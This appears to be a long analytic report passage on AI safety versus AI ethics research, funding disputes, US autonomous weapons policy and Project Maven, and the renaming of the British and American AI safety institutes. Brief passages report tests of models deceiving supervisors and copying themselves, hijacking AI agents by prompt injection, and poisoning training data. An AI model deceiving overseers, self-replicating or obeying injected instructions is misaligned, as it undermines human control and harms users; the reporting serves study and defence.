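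Roytburg and Miller's most striking claim, that contact between the fields depends on a few people, is weaker. The best-connected 5% of researchers appeared on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the fields, but the figure was 86.4% with random labels. A few prolific researchers hold together most networks of co-authors, so their importance here is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

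The boundary between the fields is also less clear than the 83.1% suggests. Of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, 51% used keywords from both fields. Co-authorship data miss links between researchers who use each other's work without writing together.

### A community outside the universities

AI safety researchers have often learned from and recruited one another outside academic departments. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many members also accept longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations deserve great weight. The community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. A computer science student might join a reading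 group, follow the forums, take a job at an AI company and then use ideas from the forums to make its models safer.

Students who already care about the distant future are more likely to join AI safety reading groups. They learn what to look for on forums, and grants and prizes reward their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers escaped some of academia's burdens by building their own intellectual system, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

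Bristow and colleagues think the dispute also stems partly from disagreement about how likely it is that someone will build an AI that nobody can control. This fits the surveys in which safety researchers were much more worried about catastrophe than other AI experts were. Even two people who studied at the same university will rank research projects differently if one expects such a system within ten years and the other thinks it impossible. Bristow and colleagues also warn that the two "camps" are stereotypes, and that many people agree with parts of both.

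Practical obstacles reinforce these differences. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did. They also saw less advantage in studying people than did researchers who combine technical and social methods. But every group wanted to do more of these studies than it did, and the experts named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money.

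After losing a major grant, one interviewee abandoned an experiment on how people interact with AI that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a paper based only on computation costs less than $1,000. The small number of safety papers that study people may therefore reflect budgets and deadlines as much as beliefs about evidence. Another interviewee, a doctoral student whose adviser wanted only better benchmark scores, planned to fit social questions into what looked like an ordinary AI doctorate.

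Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that was meant to bring the fields together. Some of the experts thought the conference still reflected safety more than ethics. A governance researcher with more than ten years' experience said that "the safety groups have money and presence". This is one person's impression, but it matches a long-standing complaint in AI ethics.

### The money on each side

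Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, grew out of effective altruism and is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals in 2025. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped bring safety ideas into the mainstream in 2022 through his donations to the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved that year when the FTX exchange went bankrupt. Ethics also had private support. In 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the investor Reid Hoffman and others created a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI.

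The US National Science Foundation funded the two fields more evenly. In 2019 it and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI. In 2023 its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme offered $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy. Amazon had its own interest in how researchers defined fairness, since Raji and Buolamwini published high error rates for its facial analysis software in 2019.

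These examples suggest that philanthropy, more than government science funding, gave safety its financial advantage, but they don't cover all the funding for either field. AI companies also pay for safety research in their own laboratories, while universities support ethics research through ordinary salaries, and both kinds of spending are hard to count. Bristow and colleagues note that some people on the safety side dispute that any imbalance exists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding may be one of the main causes of confrontation between the fields, though they did not study it.

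### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some researchers who worked on present harms objected that it drew attention to speculative risks. *Big bang, low bar* replies to an editorial from that year in the journal Nature, which urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to this distraction argument, talk of extinction uses up attention, so the public, governments and funders do less about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs.

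Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives make the public less concerned about AI's present harms. In three experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to groups. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

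The extinction stories made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, readers' ratings were 0.11 points higher. In every group, participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

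A post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true" (*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*). The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because participants read a few stories once and gave their ratings soon afterwards, while real news coverage can last for years. Participants could also rate every risk highly, since they did not have to divide a fixed number of points among the risks.

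Public attention also differs from funding, because a survey respondent can worry equally about bias and extinction while a grant committee with $20 million has to divide it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at public and policy debate more broadly in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown.

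Ethics research grew while safety papers multiplied. In Silva and Oduro's study, the number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers held steady. These figures count against the simple claim that the growth of safety research made ethics research shrink. Ethics research might still have grown faster if safety research had not grown, especially at the mainstream conferences, where safety papers outnumbered ethics papers by 1,255 to 836 in 2025.

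Whether funding for safety research reduced funding for ethics research depends on what each funder would otherwise have supported. If the National Science Foundation had not funded safety research, it might have spent more on fairness research. Open Philanthropy might instead have given more to its other causes, such as preventing pandemics, so its safety grants did not necessarily take money away from ethics researchers.

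Campaigners may have a reason to combine the two concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and argue that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI more than warnings about extinction do. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed.

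Safety has a clearer advantage over ethics in AI companies' own rules. Most leading developers have published frameworks that say when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most set no threshold for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Concern about catastrophic risks may have distracted companies from discrimination. Another possible explanation is that discrimination was already illegal in many settings, so companies could leave it to their lawyers and compliance staff, whereas few laws covered an AI system that escaped human control.

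## Autonomous weapons and targeting software, 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can choose their own targets, on 21 November 2012, long before AI companies published frameworks about losing control of their models. The directive deals mainly with the danger that such a weapon will attack the wrong target. Human rights campaigners object to a machine deciding whom to kill even if it never makes a mistake, and security specialists worry that an enemy could hack or deceive it.

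These arguments were mostly about weapons that fire by themselves. By 2026 the American military was also using software that helps people choose large numbers of targets, which its weapons policy covered in less detail.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Engaging a target means using force against it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, written for members of Congress, explains that these categories depend on what the human does, not on how advanced the technology is.

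An operator can select a particular group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general category, such as any tank of a given model.

| Example | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a tank formation that an operator chose | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| A drone searches for any tank of a certain model and attacks it | Autonomous | Required |
| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not required |
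| A weapon's software suggests targets and an operator chooses among them | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Software that is not part of a weapon system ranks targets for headquarters staff | None | The directive does not apply |

The directive focuses mainly on the "unintended engagement", in which a weapon uses force against people or objects the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The term also covers unacceptable harm to bystanders. The 2012 version already listed many possible causes, including human error, faulty code and enemy cyberattacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon aims to reduce such events to "acceptable levels" while completing its missions, but the directive does not give a number.

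The first remedy is testing. Testers have to check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and check it again after its software changes. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for more instructions. The second remedy is training, so that operators understand the weapon's limits and know how to switch its functions off.

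Some autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review. Three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops can use it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban the weapons or require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, calls the human-in-the-loop requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, made the same point before the revision. A Defense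 Department official nevertheless told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

It is hard to tell how much the senior review has achieved. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, the Pentagon said it had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official refused to discuss individual weapons. The review may have discouraged developers from proposing autonomous weapons, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted to build.

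The 2023 revision made the process easier to follow by adding a flowchart and an advisory working group. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, annotates the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Breaking Defense's sources thought the revision imposed no major new limits and might help developers by giving them a clear procedure.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. A weapon that killed only the enemy soldiers its commander intended to kill could pass every test in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. Many campaigners would still object that a machine had made the decision and that no person was clearly accountable for it. They want a treaty because better testing would not meet this objection, just as more accurate facial recognition did not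 satisfy opponents of mass surveillance. Human Rights Watch complains that the 2023 version of the directive does nothing to stop autonomous weapons from spreading.

The phrase "meaningful human control" has wide support but no agreed definition. In September 2025, 42 countries called for it in a joint statement, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development. British military doctrine also uses the phrase, but allows such control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which is close to the American wording. If 20 missiles are approaching a ship, a government could argue that the appropriate human involvement is a sailor who turns on the defences.

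Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. The group argues that an operator without a few seconds to think will approve attacks without judging them. Five seconds might be long enough to notice an obvious mistake on a screen, but not to find out who is inside a building.

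### Hacked and deceived weapons

The directive addresses security more fully than it addresses the campaigners' objection. It lists jamming, decoys, false signals and supply chain tampering among the causes of failure, and it requires repeated cybersecurity tests. An attacker who makes a weapon misidentify a target is attacking its integrity. The Pentagon spent much less of its early computer security money on integrity than on secrecy.

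The directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies covered these weapons and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

Commercial AI models create further openings for attackers. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out that military versions of these models are not fully separate from the public ones, so someone who plants misleading material on the web could affect a model's training before the military receives it. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, also warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

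### The Geneva talks

Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. Before the November meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start them, but on 21 November the members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Experts can therefore start drafting rules, but governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

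*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Both countries are developing these weapons and want few restrictions on them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

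National interest and the consensus rule explain this result better than professional habits do. Campaigners had persuaded most countries to support work on a treaty, but under the convention's consensus rule a majority cannot override Russia. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as happened with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

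### Project Maven and the Iran war

While diplomats discussed weapons that fire by themselves, the Pentagon was developing software to help people find targets. It started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video, because analysts could not watch all of it. Google worked on the project but let its contract expire after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data analysis company, later built the Maven Smart System, which combines information from many sources and helps staff plan strikes.

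In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a formal programme of record, which gives it more secure funding. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive still focuses on the drone or missile that delivers the force, although software increasingly decides what to strike and when. CSIS researchers want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

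That change alone would not cover a program that only proposes targets, because a person still has to approve the attack. CSIS also suggests a much broader test that would apply the directive to any AI agent whose actions can lead to a death. This test could cover Maven, but it might also cover software that translates an intercepted phone call or schedules a fuel delivery. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions.

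The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds. Many people could have worked at once, and planners could have chosen some targets weeks earlier, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on each decision. Still, the pace shows why human approval may be weak protection if the software supplies targets faster than staff can check them.

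### The Minab school strike

One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, so the cause was still uncertain.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Both companies have an interest in how the public understands the attack, as do officials who would rather blame software than their colleagues.

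The reported causes call for different remedies. If a database still listed the school as a military building, somebody should have updated it, and a human planner with a paper map could have made the same mistake. If officers ignored warnings, the command is at fault. Overreliance on AI would be closest to McNamara's worry that hospital staff accept software recommendations without really judging them. All three could be true, but the public evidence does not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target.

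The directive's concept of an unintended engagement would only partly fit such a case. The children's deaths would count as unintended if they went beyond what the law and the commander's intentions allowed. But the missile may have hit the building the commander chose, and then more tests of the missile would not have prevented them.

### Rules that covered targeting software

Weapons policy partly covered this software. The directive mentions software that identifies potential targets, shows them to operators or ranks them. If the software is part of a weapon system and an operator chooses the targets, the weapon is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. It still needs testing, trained operators, a legal review and controls that people can understand.

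Other rules apply even if the software is not part of a weapon:

- The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in February 2020, require all its AI to have well-defined uses and to undergo testing for safety and effectiveness.
- NATO's 2021 principles, which it revised in 2024, call for clear human responsibility for military AI. British rules from 2024 require appropriate human oversight.
- The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum-25 came with guidance that set minimum safeguards for high-impact uses of AI, including testing and human oversight.
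- The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do what they feasibly can to check that the target is military.

These rules weaken the claim that governments neglected targeting software. However, the strictest requirement, that named senior officials approve a system before anyone used it, did not apply to this software. That omission was understandable in 2012, because Project Maven did not yet exist. But the revised directive of 2023, when Maven was almost six years old, still exempted weapons whose software only suggested targets. The Pentagon had a practical reason to keep the review narrow, because a broader one would also have covered many ordinary guided weapons and slowed their development.

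People had already warned about the software, as Google employees did when they objected to Maven itself in 2018. It meets the definition of a neglected risk if the danger later proved to matter. The Minab strike would be strong evidence of that if investigators found that the software contributed. For now, the best evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza.

Khlaaf and Myers West describe how Israeli forces used AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models perform poorly in Arabic. The results could feed into other programs that recommended targets. Another program estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone signals, but it did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none.

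Errors can accumulate when one program relies on another. Suppose a translation is right 95% of the time, a program identifies the right person 90% of the time, and another finds the right address 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

Almost a quarter of the recommendations would contain at least one mistake. An officer who sees only a name and an address would have little chance of spotting the mistakes.

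On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and then review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also cancelled National Security Memorandum-25 and its guidance, and ordered officials to write a new policy on AI in national security systems. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the updated directive.

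A U.S. Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons. A Senate panel has also approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### The arms race argument

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, blame weak safeguards partly on the idea that the United States is in an AI arms race with China. They argue that officials who see losing the race as the greatest danger treat testing as lost time and accept risks they would reject in other equipment. The military then adopts unreliable systems that an enemy can exploit, so trying to stay ahead could weaken the country.

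Khlaaf and Myers West contrast current practice in military AI with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop the atomic bomb and later pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr separated the engineers' job of estimating how likely a technology is to kill people from society's job of deciding how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths per million people per year. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has set a comparable limit for military AI through democratic debate, so AI companies in effect choose their own.

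Safety engineers already have a four-level reliability scale for protective systems, such as one that shuts down a reactor. The lowest level allows a system to fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. If targeting software had to meet the same standards, the lowest level would allow up to 100 errors per thousand recommendations, and the highest an average of only 0.1.

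Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI companies of using safety engineering terms but changing their meaning. A traditional safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for one use in one setting. Companies have used the term for broader claims, such as that a model will not try to undermine its developers' safeguards. General tests of a model, including those by government institutes, cannot replace tests of a particular military system. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general.

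The paper quotes companies' own documents, which is good evidence that they changed the terms, but it has less evidence that the military lowered its standards as a result. Its main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that evaluated generative AI and was replaced by a unit designed for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The paper does not compare the tests that a weapon had to pass before and after the talk of an arms race began, and much of that information is probably secret. The 2023 directive still required weapons to follow MIL-STD-882E, the safety standard that Khlaaf recommends.

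The later NSPM-11 fits the argument only in part. It says earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and promises an AI advantage over all adversaries, but it also requires rigorous testing and gives officials 120 days to draft common test methods.

CSIS responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and an enemy can make them useless by jamming it. Delay can also leave people in danger. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. CSIS adds that Russia learns from every autonomous system it uses in Ukraine.

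The size of this risk is uncertain. CSIS writes that Russia already uses fully autonomous systems, but also that no country has yet fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission by itself. Its immediate advice is to experiment in American training exercises. Khlaaf and Myers West could accept this, because the process they defend includes realistic trials before combat. CSIS and the two researchers disagree more about whether the military should wait for a fixed safety limit before it uses a system in war.

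The Pentagon is seeking more money to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal 2027, the department requested about $54 billion for the group, roughly 240 times as much.

### Where AI professionals draw the line

Machine learning researchers accept some military work. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics. Horowitz co-wrote the survey before joining the Pentagon. In a smaller survey published in 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, most of the 160 American AI professionals were positive or neutral about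 Pentagon-funded projects. Both surveys predate the wars in Gaza and Iran, so opinions may have changed.

The researchers in the first survey distinguished weapons that attack by themselves from other military technology, much as the directive did. Anthropic made a similar distinction in early 2026, when it refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A limit on fully autonomous weapons does not stop the military from using Claude to help people choose targets, as it reportedly did in Maven.

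The Pentagon responded by blacklisting Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. NSPM-11 then directed agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Anthropic had described its limits as a safeguard, but the White House treated a supplier's power to enforce them as a security weakness.

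## The renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

In 2025 the British and American governments each removed the word "safety" from the name of their institute for testing advanced AI models. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Critics feared that the governments were giving up on fairness and long-term risks, but the minister in charge of the British institute said its work would stay the same. The institutes' budgets, staff lists and publications show how much their work changed after the renaming.

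### The remits in 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* traces the institute to a taskforce that had already changed its name once. Its researchers would study risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

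The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for its early tests:

- **Dual-use capabilities.** Can a model help somebody commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or make a chemical or biological weapon?
- **Societal impacts.** Does it give biased answers, harm privacy or manipulate people?
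- **System safety and security.** Can users break its safeguards, or can thieves steal the model?
- **Loss of control.** Can it deceive its supervisors, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene?

DSIT defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It defined AI security more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who want to disrupt them, damage them or steal information. The institute's remit included both safety and security.

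Even then, ministers gave bias less attention than extreme risks. The Bletchley summit focused on misuse and loss of control. In its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the UK government said other international forums were the best place to deal with misinformation, discrimination and mass automation.

Joe Biden's administration created the American AI Safety Institute within NIST, the standards agency that also tests facial recognition software, at about the same time. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the two institutes would help develop safety standards, build the capacity to test advanced models, and share information.

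### The remits in 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained it ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee. The institute would study "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other programmes in the department. He kept loss of control in the remit, warning that risks might also come "from the models themselves".

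The dangers on Kyle's list do not fit DSIT's 2023 definition of AI security. For example, a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write fake emails is not attacking the chatbot. Under the old definitions, weapons, fraud and child abuse are AI safety problems, because they are harms that people cause with AI. "Security" in the new name means protecting the public and the country, which is closer to how police and intelligence agencies use the word than to how computer security specialists use it.

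Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute on 3 June 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the renamed institute would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American and foreign AI systems, look for hidden malicious functions in adversaries' systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

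| Risk | Britain, 2023 | Britain, 2025 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed | Included, with a new team | Not listed |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Not listed |
| Foreign AI systems | Not singled out | Included, like any others | A main focus |

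Kyle used the language of security to justify the institute's work. Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", but then kept national security testing as one of the centre's main tasks.

### Securitisation

Calling something a security matter can change who may act on it and how. The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this idea, called securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Somebody with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, often the state. If the audience accepts this, the government can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience does not, the declaration is only an attempt at securitisation. The theory concerns the effects of the label, so it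 applies whether or not the threat is real.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to handle problems through ordinary politics, where people can debate them openly. If a chatbot gives worse career advice to poorer teenagers, journalists, courts and consumer groups can all investigate. But if it explains how to make a nerve agent, the government may restrict the tests to people with security clearances and keep the results secret.

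If the renamings securitised AI risk, we would expect security agencies to have gained authority, the institutes to have become more secretive, and work on harms unrelated to security to have lost support.

### What the British institute did next

Most of the British institute's research continued. According to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start". Both seem to have been largely right, except about bias.

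| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £100 million to start the taskforce | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 |
| Research staff | About 24 researchers in February 2024 | More than 100 technical staff by 2026 |
| Grants | £4 million at first, with plans for £8.5 million | More than £15 million |

The institute's staff grew, but the figures are two years apart, so some of the growth probably came before the renaming. The renaming did not bring a larger budget either. The figures in DSIT (2025) imply a 9% cut after 2025/26, before accounting for inflation, although the department describes the money as enough to "maintain current operations".

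The AI Security Institute's leaders come from several professions. Its listed interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a governance team at OpenAI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Summerfield, a neuroscientist, was already running the institute's work on societal impacts in early 2024.

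When the government announced the new name, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the institute no longer seemed to be concentrating on AI that escapes human control. The letter to Onwurah contradicted this, and so did the institute's later work. Its May 2025 research agenda put more emphasis on alignment and methods for controlling models, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*.

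The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of whether models can copy themselves. The success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though researchers had not yet seen a model try this without prompting. Such work became more urgent in 2026, when AI models entered real systems during tests.

The new name affected some of the grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund, with up to £200,000 per project, for subjects such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. Meyer reported that an earlier call for proposals had also covered AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces social biases in transport and emergency services.

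### What happened to the work on bias

The British institute had done its own research on bias. It gave language models profiles of imaginary teenagers, varying each teenager's sex and parents' jobs, and asked for career advice (AI Safety Institute, 2024). For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, one model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time. Earlier tests had often used abstract measures of bias, but this one used advice that could affect a person's earnings.

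A year before the renaming, the institute was already planning to concentrate its societal research on "psychological and epistemic impacts", or effects on people's minds and beliefs. One of its published case studies covered bias, but it did not list bias among its priorities for testing new models. Researchers had therefore partly begun the change that the renaming made official.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the government appeared to be "signaling it no longer sees bias and discrimination as a priority". He was also unsure whether anyone else would deal with these harms.

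In his letter, Kyle assigned responsibility for bias to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination, and to DSIT's work on AI assurance, which helps organisations adopt AI responsibly. He did not say who would test the newest models for bias before release. The institute was well placed to do this because AI companies gave it early access to their models.

The AI Security Institute continued other societal research, and in June 2026 it was still recruiting for its Societal Impacts team, according to its *Research Engineer* advertisement. Another team studies the effects of widespread AI use, and the institute mentions chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that undermine learning in schools. In April 2026 researchers published work on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. None of these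 subjects is obviously a matter of national security, so the word "security" alone can't explain why the institute dropped discrimination as a subject.

In the United States, the change went beyond the institute. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work. Another part of NIST continued to help organisations assess the negative effects of AI.

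The Action Plan also directed NIST to test Chinese models for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The American centre has since reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeat the party's narratives. Officials thus kept one kind of bias on the agenda by treating it as foreign influence.

In Britain, bias in the newest models meets two parts of the definition of a neglected risk, because the institute's own researchers had pointed it out and it was then removed from the institute's remit. Nobody has shown how much harm followed. The British government returned to the subject of bias in November 2026, when the Home Office proposed independent bias tests for police facial recognition.

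### The American centre's work

In an opinion article, Carvao (2025) called the American renaming a sign of a deeper shift from public accountability and reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competition. This describes Lutnick's statement well, but much of the centre's technical work began under the old name.

The clearest example is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The Biden administration set it up in November 2024, more than six months before the renaming, with the AI Safety Institute as chair. Its first members included the Defense Department, the NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to test models together for dangers in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and conventional military capabilities. By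 May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The centre's research on prompt injection also began under its old name and continued under the new one. Researchers built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tested whether attackers could hijack an AI agent working in it. They published the first experiments in January 2025. Later they built a system that searches automatically for stronger attacks, because NIST found that ordinary tests often make models look more robust than they are. This research is AI security in DSIT's original sense. The centre has since used the system to compare American models with Chinese ones, which reflects its new remit.

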